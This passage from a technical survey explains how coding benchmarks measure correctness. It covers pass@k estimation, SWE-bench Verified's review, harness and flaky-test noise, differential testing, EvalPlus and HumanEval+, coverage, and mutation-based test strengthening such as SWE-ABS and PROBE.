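With p = 0.3, the unbiased estimates average 0.832 over many sets of ten, while the naive ones average 0.760. The observed pass rate equals p on average, but the naive formula is curved, so an unlucky set lowers the estimate more than an equally lucky set raises it.

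A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks and can't be calculated from the average pass@1. A model that always solves one task and never solves another has a pass@1 and a pass@5 of 50%. A model that solves each task half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@5 is 97%. On HumanEval, the largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8%, a pass@10 of 46.8% and a pass@100 of 72.3%.

Pass@100 describes what a user could get by generating 100 programs and using the tests to find a good one. Many users have no such tests. Chen and colleagues compared selection with and without tests for Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions. At least one of 100 samples passed on 77.5% of tasks, but the sample with the highest average probability per token passed on only 44.5%. Generating more samples also makes it more likely that a wrong program will pass weak tests.

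### Variation between samples and tasks

A benchmark score depends on which programs the model generated and which tasks the benchmark contains. If the tasks are treated as a random selection from a larger population, a score s from one program per task on N tasks has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/N). This is 3.9 percentage points for a score of 50% on HumanEval's 164 tasks, and 1.8 points for 80% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Generating more programs per task reduces the error from sampling programs but not the error from the choice of tasks. It helps to compare two models on the same tasks, because both scores then reflect the same mix of easy and hard ones.

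*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs. It tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and sampling setting on SWE-bench Verified, running each ten times. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Some papers claim improvements of two or three points from a single run, and Bjarnason and colleagues point out that such improvements could be due to chance.

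Setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, didn't remove the variation. Small rounding differences in the calculations can still change which token it picks, and one early change can lead an agent to a different solution.

The pass^k score is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n samples pass a task's tests, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For 3 passes in 10 samples, pass@2 is 0.533 and pass^2 is 0.067. One evaluated agent had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 is too optimistic for a developer who plans to run an agent once and merge the result.

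### From functions to repositories

HumanEval and MBPP contain short, self-contained functions. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from tasks that require fixing bugs or adding features in existing software. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing or where the software failed to install or run. This left 2,294 tasks.

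The model gets the issue's text and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and has to produce a patch. It doesn't see the tests. The harness applies the patch and runs two kinds of test:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and pass with the developers' fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the developers' fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that already worked.

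The patch has to pass both the fail-to-pass and the pass-to-pass tests. Suppose a project contains candidate A's leap-year code, and a user reports that it gets 2000 wrong. The developers add the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years, along with a test for 2000, which is the fail-to-pass test. The existing tests for 2019, 2020 and 1900 are the pass-to-pass tests. A patch that accepts every year divisible by 4 fixes 2000 but breaks 1900, so it fails. A patch that adds `or year == 2000` to the old condition passes every test, although it is still wrong for 1600 and 2400.

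The median SWE-bench task has 51 pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing behaviour still works. About 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, which checks the fix itself.

The opposite error, rejecting a correct patch, was the main reason for creating SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn in which a setting called `copy` had no effect. The test requires a deprecation warning for the setting in the developers' exact words. The issue doesn't mention this warning, so a model that hadn't seen the fix would be very unlikely to pass.

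OpenAI had experienced Python developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three of them independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of the three gave a 2 or 3 on either question, or if it had another major problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% of the tasks failed the review, though OpenAI acknowledges that using the harshest of three ratings probably removed some good ones. About 540 tasks remained. OpenAI kept as many as possible of those that would take a developer over an hour, then chose others at random to reach 500.

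GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks. Austin and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale when they cleaned up 100 MBPP problems and their model's score on them rose from 63% to 79%.

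The reviewers did not rate whether the tests would accept a wrong patch. They could use a free-text field to mention tests that were easy to cheat, but this is much weaker than a systematic check. So "Verified" mostly means that a correct solution has a fair chance of passing. This makes it less surprising that Kachroo and colleagues later found so many passing patches that behave differently from the reference.

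### Noise from the harness

Correct code can fail because of a flaky test, which sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for instance because it depends on timing or random numbers. Since a patch has to pass every test, even rare failures add up. SWE-bench tasks have about 121 tests on average. If each test had an independent 0.1% chance of failing at random, a correct patch to a task with that many tests would fail about 11% of the time.

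Running the tests repeatedly on one machine won't find every flaky test. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) covers 137 tests that earlier research had identified as flaky. Only 62 of them (45.3%) gave varying results on different hardware, and 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs.

Time limits can reject correct but slow programs. When Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 samples per introductory APPS problem, Codex solved 25.0% of the problems under a limit of 3 seconds per test. Counting programs as correct if they timed out but never gave a wrong answer would have raised this to 27.8%.

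Memory and processor limits also affect scores, especially for agents, which run code while they work as well as when the harness tests the result. In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, differed by 6 points between the most and least generous limits. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Terminal-Bench now sets its limits by running tasks with far more resources than they need, then choosing a level that doesn't affect the scores.

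Test results can also change after a benchmark's release, because a test may depend on a particular version of Python or on a library that has since changed. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) also lists network availability as a cause. Packaging dependencies in advance helps, but the environments still need maintenance. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. The missing 23 could shift a score on the full set by several points.

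The harness can also record results incorrectly. In an example from *SWE-Cycle* (2026), all 108 tests passed for Apache Lucene, a search library, but the harness recorded a failure because it expected the output format of a different build tool. The opposite error is harder to notice because good scores don't prompt complaints. *Position* (2026) describes a harness that recorded every script failure as a success, which its developers found out only by examining the database.

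The simplest check is to run the reference through the harness. *Audit the Scaffold* (2026) did this for 50 SWE-bench tasks in its own harness, and the known-correct patch failed on 23. Nine failures came from using the wrong test program for the Django and SymPy projects, and seven from test names that no longer matched the recorded ones. A similar check in *TDD-Bench Verified* (2024) found problems even among the 500 tasks that had passed expert review. The researchers couldn't recreate the environment for 7, and in 44 others the tests either didn't go from failing to passing or never ran the lines that the reference patch changed. Running the reference only catches false rejections, so an evaluator should also run a program known to be wrong, which ought to expose a harness that always reports success.

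### Scores since 2021

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | May 2021 | 10,000 | 1.1% (GPT-Neo, one attempt) |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 164 | 28.8% (Codex, pass@1) |
| MBPP | August 2021 | 974 | 59.6% (Google model, any of 80 samples) |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2,294 | 1.96% (Claude 2, one attempt) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 33.2% (GPT-4o, one attempt) |

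By mid-2024, leading models passed about nine in ten HumanEval tasks on the first attempt. HumanEval and MBPP no longer distinguish the best models from one another, and developers seldom report scores on them or on APPS for new releases. Liu and colleagues created HumanEval+ by adding many more tests to HumanEval, which showed that the original tests were too weak.

SWE-bench Verified took longer to reach that point. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a best score of 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That gain is no larger than the widest gap Bjarnason and colleagues saw between runs of a single, weaker agent. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because an audit found tests that still reject correct solutions, and because models had seen some of the solutions in training. Three leading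 models from different companies could reproduce details of certain tasks or their reference patches from memory, including the exact code change in one case. A recalled patch may be correct, but passing the tests with it is little evidence that the model could fix a bug it had never seen. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but has since estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's public tasks are broken.

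## Comparing candidate and reference on many generated inputs

A fixed suite contains only the inputs that somebody wrote down. If the evaluator can run the reference, a program can generate the inputs and the reference can supply the right answers. This is differential testing, and in its simplest form it is a short loop:

```python
def find_difference(reference, candidate, generate, n):
    for _ in range(n):
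        x = generate()
        if reference(deepcopy(x)) != candidate(deepcopy(x)):
            return x      # a counterexample
    return None           # no difference found
```

Each program gets its own copy of the input, because a program that sorts a list in place would otherwise change the input the other receives. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by rerunning both programs on it.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes the work on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL that made the method known. Engineers gave the same generated program to several compilers and looked for disagreements. They had no trusted reference, so a person had to work out which compiler was at fault. Companies now often compare a changed version of their software with the version already in use. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han) reports a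 survey of 117 engineers at Google who do this. The engineers liked not having to write expected outputs, but complained that the tests were slow and the results noisy. They used differential tests alongside ordinary unit tests.

### Generating permitted inputs

A C compiler that receives random characters reports an error almost at once, and most of its code never runs. McKeeman therefore ranks test inputs on seven levels, from character strings up to realistic C programs that compile, run and conform to the language standard. Engineers have to build knowledge of C into the generator to reach the higher levels.

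Ordinary functions also have requirements for their inputs. A binary search expects a sorted list, and on an unsorted one a correct candidate may return something different from the reference. *DIFUZZI* has a language model write an input generator for each reference. For binary search, the generator produces sorted lists of distinct integers and takes the search value either from the list or at random, so that the tests include both values that are in the list and values that aren't. DIFUZZI tries the generator 100 times on the reference and asks the model for repairs if anything fails. A fuzzer, which produces many inputs by making random changes, then feeds the generator. It records which parts of both programs each input reaches and steers towards code that hasn't run yet. Tracking the candidate's code helps find mistakes like candidate B's false exception for the year 4000, because the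 reference contains no code that mentions 4000.

By default, DIFUZZI stops after 1,000 distinct inputs or 60 seconds. In a trial on 500 pairs of Python and Java programs, it caught every wrong candidate made by one small edit to the reference, and 92% of the wrong candidates that a person or model wrote independently. These figures cover only candidates that failed the benchmarks' own tests, so they don't show how well it detects wrong programs that pass those tests.

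Its developers had studied such programs earlier. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) asked six models to simplify or speed up the reference solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. They compared each rewritten program with the original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of 3,538 rewrites, 933 (26%) behaved differently, and 202 of those passed all the benchmark's tests. The APPS tests missed about the same share of the differing rewrites as the MBPP tests, although APPS has seven times as many tests per problem. If the rewrites that matched on every generated input also passed the tests, about 7% of the passing rewrites were wrong.

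### Comparing the results

Whether two results count as different depends on what the task requires. One HumanEval task asks for the distinct elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. Liu and colleagues show a ChatGPT solution that sorts these elements and then converts them to a set, which doesn't preserve the order. The program passes the original tests because Python lists a set of 2, 3 and 4 in increasing order. But when both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8. An evaluator has to compare order to catch this error, but doing so would reject correct programs if the task allowed any order.

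Comparing a candidate's output with the reference's can fail when a problem has many valid answers. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of topological sorting, where a program must list items so that each comes after the ones it depends on. With n items and no dependencies, there are n! valid answers, too many to store, so the evaluator needs a checking program to verify the order.

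The comparison also needs limits on running time and rounding differences. Liu and colleagues allow a candidate four times as long as the reference on each test, or 200 milliseconds if that is longer. By default, they also allow decimal results to differ from the reference's by up to one millionth.

### EvalPlus and HumanEval+

Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to enlarge existing benchmarks by differential testing. For each HumanEval task, it prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing test inputs to generate difficult ones, which yields about 30 seed inputs. The reference then computes the expected outputs, which avoids the errors that *Judging Is Not Enumerating* found in the expected outputs of most suites written entirely by models. ChatGPT can also produce inputs that satisfy conditions a random generator fails to meet, such as a string being a palindrome,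 but it is too slow and expensive to write hundreds of inputs for every task.

EvalPlus therefore generates more inputs by mutating the seeds. It picks an input from its pool at random and makes a small change that suits the data type. It adds 1 to a number or subtracts 1 from it. In a list, it removes an element, repeats one or inserts a mutated copy of one, and it changes strings and dictionaries in similar ways. If the new input meets the task's contract (conditions such as `assert n > 0`), EvalPlus adds it to the pool and may mutate it again. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task, about 80 times as many as the original.

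Small changes tend to keep inputs valid but also close to the seeds. For the leap-year function, the seed 2000 leads to 1999 and 2001, and it would take 2,000 increments to reach 4000. Candidate B would probably pass unless ChatGPT generated 4000 as a seed.

Running 764 tests on every sample takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues also looked for a smaller suite that works nearly as well. They tried three measures of what a suite achieves: the branches of the reference it runs, the mutants (copies of the reference with one deliberate bug) it catches, and the wrong programs from other models it catches. For each measure, a greedy algorithm kept adding the test that contributed the most of what the full suite achieved and the smaller suite still lacked. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt.

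| Suite | Tests per task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4 | 73.2 |
| Reduced, same branches | 11.3 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| Reduced, same mutants | 11.4 | 82.9 | 69.5 |
| Reduced, same wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7 | 65.2 |
| Reduced, all three | 16.1 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Full HumanEval+ | 764.1 | 76.2 | 63.4 |

Tests that had caught other models' mistakes reproduce four fifths of the drop in GPT-4's score, compared with one fifth for tests chosen for branch coverage. This suggests that the models of 2023 often failed on the same inputs, so a newer model with different weaknesses might pass the small suite more easily.

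Almost every score fell across the 26 models. The largest relative drop was 19.3% for pass@1 and 28.9% for pass@100. Of the 145 GPT-4 programs that had passed the original tests, 20 failed the new ones, or about one in seven.

Some rankings changed too. On the original tests, ChatGPT scored 73.2%, the same as WizardCoder-CodeLlama and higher than Phind-CodeLlama (71.3%). On HumanEval+, ChatGPT scored 63.4%, below both of these open models (WizardCoder 64.6%, Phind 67.1%). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that weak tests can produce wrong rankings. The evidence is thin, since WizardCoder leads by only two tasks out of 164 and the scores come from a single program per task, generated at temperature 0. When Liu and colleagues sampled programs at random instead, ChatGPT stayed ahead of WizardCoder and behind Phind on both sets of tests.

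The enlarged tests would have been misleading if the references were wrong, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all 164 references and compared the old versions with the new. They found 18 defects: ten logic errors, five unhandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three solutions that ran too slowly. One faulty reference checks whether a date is valid. Its rule for rejecting dates in 30-day months has the form `short_month and day < 1 or day > 30`. Python groups `and` before `or`, so the rule rejects day 31 in every month, including 31 December. None of the original tests revealed this. Differential testing against the old reference would have failed every correct candidate on that date.

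HumanEval+ is now close to solved, though researchers still use it, as in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), frontier models got only 3% to 12% of programs wrong on a sample of 24 tasks. Their mistakes were ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one number short, which almost any test of that code would catch.

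### Programming contests

A year before EvalPlus, researchers at DeepMind found the same weakness in tests for programming contests. Contest websites often don't publish all their tests, so datasets of contest problems have to rely on the public ones. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) estimated how many wrong programs such tests accept. From each dataset, the researchers chose 50 problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and read one passing program for each.

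| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before changes | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

"Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode" introduced the CodeContests dataset and added tests to it by mutating existing inputs, keeping a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output. It also dropped validation and test problems that still had too few tests. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%, but the 4% is only two programs out of 50, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. Nearly half of the accepted programs were still either wrong or too slow for the contest's limits.

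These percentages are much higher than the one in seven for GPT-4, partly because wrong programs had many chances to pass. The researchers let the model make 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests.

The improved dataset also had the opposite fault of rejecting correct programs. Wang and colleagues' *CodeContests+* used validators, programs that check an input against the rules in the problem statement, and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests were valid. For example, a graph for topological sorting might contain a cycle, so no valid order exists. Thirty correct programs can agree on the output for an input that the problem forbids, so their agreement doesn't make the input valid. When the researchers ran human submissions with known verdicts, the tests for more than 4,000 of about 10,000 problems rejected at least 90% of correct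 programs.

Missing checkers were the other main cause. The AlphaCode researchers had estimated that a quarter of their validation problems have several valid outputs, but they accepted only the answer that most human solutions gave. They knew this would fail some correct programs, but accepting any answer from a human solution would have let through many more wrong programs. *CodeContests+* instead has language models write a generator, a validator and, where necessary, a checker for each problem. *AutoCode* (2025) divides the work in the same way, using the validator to prevent false rejections and the generator to prevent false acceptances.

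All these generators use the problem or the reference, not the candidate's code. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model that code and has the model look for an input that makes the program fail. The model can run small experiments to check for suspected bugs, then write a program that generates the full-sized input. Adding these inputs to *CodeContests+* raised the share of wrong submissions that the tests reject from about 85% to 96%, and the tests still accepted 96% of correct ones. The inputs were aimed at wrong submissions from the same collection, so the gain on new mistakes may be smaller. Recent models' pass@1 scores fell by only 1.7 to 3.5 points.

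### Accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified

Differential testing is harder for a whole repository because a useful test may have to set up a database or build several objects before it reaches the changed code. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) tried it on 877 patches, written by three coding agents, that had passed SWE-bench Verified.

The first check used the developers' own tests. The benchmark's harness runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Running every test file exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%), not counting failures caused by flaky tests or code-formatting rules. One patch for the web framework Django changed how session data is encoded, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. If those 68 patches had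 not counted as correct, the agents' scores would have been 4.5 points lower on average.

The researchers then built PatchDiff, which generates tests aimed at the changed code:

1. PatchDiff runs the project's tests under both patches and records which functions lead to the changed code. It selects up to ten that the developers' tests call directly, preferring those with the fewest steps in between.
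2. For each function, it shows GPT-4o-mini the two patches and the surrounding code. It asks for tests that pass under one patch and fail under the other, and gives the model two chances to repair tests that don't work.
3. It runs each test 20 times under each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

PatchDiff found a difference from the reference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had not revealed the difference for 215 of these. Two general-purpose test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences among the 133 patches on which the researchers could try them, while PatchDiff found differences for 56. Pynguin and CoverUp failed to produce any test file for most of the patches, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of their tests.

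### When a difference is not an error

To find out how many of the 260 patches were wrong, the researchers examined 77 by hand. They judged 22 wrong (28.6%) and 4 correct (5.2%), and could not decide about the other 51 (66.2%).

Half of the 22 wrong patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In the mathematics library SymPy, for instance, creating a point with real coordinates could produce an error about imaginary numbers when automatic evaluation was off. The model's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, so the library accepted points that had them. Six other patches fixed the reported problem for only some inputs.

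For two of the four correct patches, the difference came from a change in the reference that was unrelated to the issue. For the other two, the generated test used an invalid input. McKeeman had run into the same problem with compilers, because the C standard doesn't specify the result of some operations, so two correct compilers may handle them differently. When a program produced a difference, McKeeman's team reran it with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the standard's rules.

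Most of the undecided cases arose because the issue didn't specify the relevant behaviour. For example, a user of the plotting library Matplotlib reported an error when saving certain figures to a file. Both patches fix the error, but after the figure is loaded again, its drawing surface is accessible with the reference patch and not with the model's. The issue doesn't cover this, so neither the model nor a reviewer could determine which result the developers wanted.

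The reference can also be wrong. In another SymPy issue, the library left out the comma that Python requires when writing a one-element tuple, as in `(1,)`. The reference adds a comma to every tuple, so it writes an empty tuple as `(,)`, which isn't valid Python. The model's patch correctly writes `()`, so failing it for this difference would penalise correct behaviour.

The researchers estimate that 11.0% of all accepted patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points. They applied the 28.6% from their sample to all 260 differing patches, then added 23 that had failed the developers' tests but in which PatchDiff detected no difference. The 11.0% estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable, and it would rise to about 31% if all of them were wrong. Neither number includes wrong patches that both the developers' tests and PatchDiff missed.

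Once a reviewer confirms that a generated test exposes a real error, the benchmark's maintainers can add the test to the suite to catch the same mistake in later patches without another review. Other researchers have strengthened SWE-bench with tests designed to catch mutants.

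## Coverage and mutants: measuring what a test suite misses

Anyone who wants to strengthen a benchmark first has to find out what its tests miss. Coverage shows which parts of a program the tests run. Mutation testing introduces many small bugs into the program and counts how many cause a test to fail.

### Coverage of the leap-year functions

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run. Each leap-year function has a single line in its body, so a test on any year gives 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur during the tests. An `if`, for example, has two outcomes, true and false. If the whole `return` expression counts as one decision, testing 2019 and 2020 gives 100% branch coverage, because the expression is False for 2019 and True for 2020.

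Condition coverage is stricter and requires every comparison inside the expression to come out both true and false. Python skips the rest of an `and` or `or` once the result is settled, so some comparisons in the reference don't run for every year:

| Year | `year % 4 == 0` | `year % 100 != 0` | `year % 400 == 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | False | not run | not run |
| 2020 | True | True | not run |
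| 1900 | True | False | False |
| 2000 | True | False | **True** |

Candidate A contains only the first two comparisons. The original tests (2019, 2020 and 1900) make each of them true at least once and false at least once, so A has full condition coverage even though it is wrong. Measuring A's coverage can't reveal the missing rule for 400, because A has no code for that rule. Measuring coverage of the reference shows that the tests never make the third comparison true, and any year that does so also exposes A's mistake.

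Adding the year 2000 to the tests completes coverage of the reference, but candidate B still passes. B's extra comparison, `year % 4000 != 0`, is never false in these tests, and an evaluator would see this only by measuring B's coverage too.

Full coverage of both programs isn't enough either. Suppose a candidate has 1000 where the reference has 400. The four years in the table cover every condition in both programs, and the candidate passes, but it is wrong on 1600 and 3000. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a test checks anything. A test that calls the function on all four years and discards the results has the same coverage as one that compares every result with the reference's.

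### How well coverage predicts bug detection

In the best-known study, from 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes compared the coverage of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems with the share of deliberate bugs each suite caught. Larger suites tend to have higher coverage and catch more bugs simply because they contain more tests, so the researchers also compared suites of equal size and found a low to moderate correlation. *Silent Success* (2026) reports their conclusion that coverage should not be a quality target.

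Results for real bugs are mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. In the first, coverage correlated moderately with bug detection in one large system and strongly in another. In the second, a study of 100 open-source Java projects, coverage had no significant correlation with the number of bugs found after release. Chekam and colleagues found that detection improves markedly only once coverage is high. What the tests check seems to matter more. Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between the number of assertions in a suite and its effectiveness, according to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020).

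Test suites written by language models often reach nearly full coverage, so coverage varies little between suites and is a poor predictor of how many bugs each one catches. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), line coverage had a correlation of only 0.11 with the share of deliberately inserted bugs caught.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) tested this on real bugs. Eleven models wrote tests for 318 Java methods, each with a buggy and a fixed version. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the fixed version and failed on the buggy one. When the tests were written from the fixed code, models with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings). Among suites from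 a single model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. Coverage can therefore help to compare models as test writers, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular suite is good enough.

When the models were given the buggy code instead, the correlation was weak in every comparison. One buggy method treated the text "abc" as different from the same text stored in another Java type, and the model wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. An evaluator who generates tests from a candidate's code also risks producing tests that require its bugs.

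*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of the task description a test suite covers, instead of how much of the code. In suites of three tests, the chance of detecting a fault was 7 to 9 percentage points higher with full coverage of the description than with none. The effect disappeared in larger suites, which already caught most faults.

### Mutation testing

If any test fails on a mutant (a copy of the program with one small change), the suite "kills" it, and if every test passes, the mutant survives. Tools create mutants with fixed operators, such as swapping `and` with `or`, altering a number or replacing a condition with False. Here are six mutants of the leap-year reference:

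| Change | 2019, 2020, 1900 | With 2000 added |
|---|---|---|
| `and` becomes `or` | fails on 2019 | fails |
| `or` becomes `and` | fails on 2020 | fails |
| `year % 100 != 0` becomes `year % 100 == 0` | fails on 2020 | fails |
| `year % 400 == 0` becomes `False` | **survives** | fails on 2000 |
| 400 becomes 1000 | **survives** | **survives** |
| `year % 4 == 0` becomes `year % 4 <= 0` | **survives** | **survives** |

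The fourth mutant behaves exactly like candidate A, so someone who had never seen A could learn from it that the suite needs a test like 2000. The fifth leads to another test, such as 1600, that full coverage didn't require.

No test can kill the last mutant. In Python, the remainder after dividing by 4 is never negative, so `<= 0` and `== 0` mean the same thing and the mutant is equivalent to the reference. The mutation score leaves such mutants out:

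mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The original tests score 3/5, adding 2000 raises the score to 4/5, and adding 1600 raises it to 5/5. But the evaluator must know which surviving mutants are equivalent, and no algorithm can decide that for every program. In practice, a person or a model examines the survivors, or the evaluator accepts a score that can't reach 100%.

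Candidate B passes even the suite with a perfect score, because the operators above change or remove something in the reference, whereas B adds a condition. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study with a similar finding for real software: suites that kill more mutants also tend to detect more real faults, but some real faults resemble no standard mutant. Researchers now also ask language models to write mutants, and these can be closer to the mistakes a programmer would make.

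### SWE-ABS

Two 2026 projects used mutants to strengthen SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) began by improving coverage. They gave GPT-5 each task's issue, reference patch and developer tests and had it write extra tests. They then used program slicing, which traces how values and decisions flow through code, to find the lines that affect the patch or depend on it. If the tests didn't run some of those lines, GPT-5 wrote more tests.

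In the next stage, the model wrote mutants that still passed the original tests, up to two for each reference patch. In one task's file format, "NO" marks a missing value in any mix of capitals and small letters. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", which the existing tests never tried. The model then wrote tests to kill the wrong mutants that survived.

Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%) and affected 251 of the 500 tasks. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and all 30 agents changed rank. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

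Most of that effect came from the first batch of extra tests, which caught wrong patches in 190 tasks before slicing or mutants were used. Slicing raised the total to 198, and mutants raised it to 251. The method had a similar effect on a sample of 150 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, lowering scores by 16.5 points, so difficult tasks don't necessarily come with strong tests.

Yu and colleagues had the model loosen tests that depended on the reference's incidental choices, so that candidates wouldn't fail for making different ones. For instance, a loosened test might check that an error message named the right columns instead of matching its exact words. The model also relaxed any test that failed a mutant judged equivalent to the reference in three model votes.

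Despite these safeguards, the researchers found over-strict tests in 53 of the 500 tasks when they inspected them all by hand. For example, one reference patch shortened some displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test required every patch to do the same, although the issue set no limit. The researchers corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683. The model calls cost about $2.50 per task, excluding the manual inspection.

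Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One issue asked Django's developers to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference converts the password to text first, and 25 patches failed a new test because they didn't convert a numeric password. Omitting the conversion could crash a real system, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords.

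### PROBE

In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from mutants, which their tool, PROBE, made from each reference patch with 32 standard operators and with GPT-5-mini. PROBE then filtered out the mutants that seemed equivalent to the patch. In 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one remaining mutant passed the original tests. GPT-5-mini produced such mutants in 380 tasks, and the operators did so in only 50. More than half of the mutants that passed had an altered condition.

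In a sample of 77 tasks, the most common reason for survival was that the tests used too few inputs (56%). In another 20%, the tests did not run a path that the patch had changed. In 17%, they ran the right code but checked too little of the result, which higher line coverage would not fix.

PROBE then asked the model for tests that pass on the reference and fail on a surviving variant. To avoid over-strict tests, it limited them to the software's public functions. It also rewrote the reference in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and discarded any test that failed on a rewritten version. A language model then screened out remaining tests that depended on the reference's details. These checks removed 23% of the tests and left 1,014 across 211 tasks.

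The rewrites can only catch tests that depend on how the code is written. If the original reference cuts text at 42 characters, a rewritten one does too, so every version would pass a test that requires that limit. The language model's screening has to catch such a test. The equivalent mutants in SWE-ABS have the same weakness, which may help explain why over-strict tests got through.

The new tests rejected 329 patches from the ten leading agents, about 8.5% of those that had passed. Scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points. The top four agents kept their ranks, but several below them changed rank. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the rejected patches and found at most one questionable rejection. Even if only one of the 66 was rejected unfairly, the share of unfair rejections among all the rejected patches could still be about 7%.

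SWE-ABS rejected many more patches from the same submissions than PROBE did. Of the 394 accepted patches in the agent TRAE's submission, SWE-ABS rejected 83 and PROBE rejected 32. PROBE keeps a test only if it kills a surviving variant, so it can miss mistakes that no variant resembles. Some of SWE-ABS's extra rejections may be unfair, as the password example suggests. The 11% that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated with PatchDiff lies between the two overall rates.

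PROBE probably missed many wrong patches. Li and colleagues also ran UTBoost, an earlier tool that adds model-written tests, on the same agents' patches. UTBoost rejected 129 patches, only 14 of which were among PROBE's 329.

### Scoring suites against right and wrong programs

Mutants are substitutes for the wrong programs that a test suite will later need to catch. An evaluator who already has real wrong programs can score the suite on those directly. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,840 programming-contest problems and an average of 37 wrong human submissions for each. Its detection rate is the share of wrong programs that a suite catches, and its verifier accuracy is the share of problems for which the suite catches every known wrong program.

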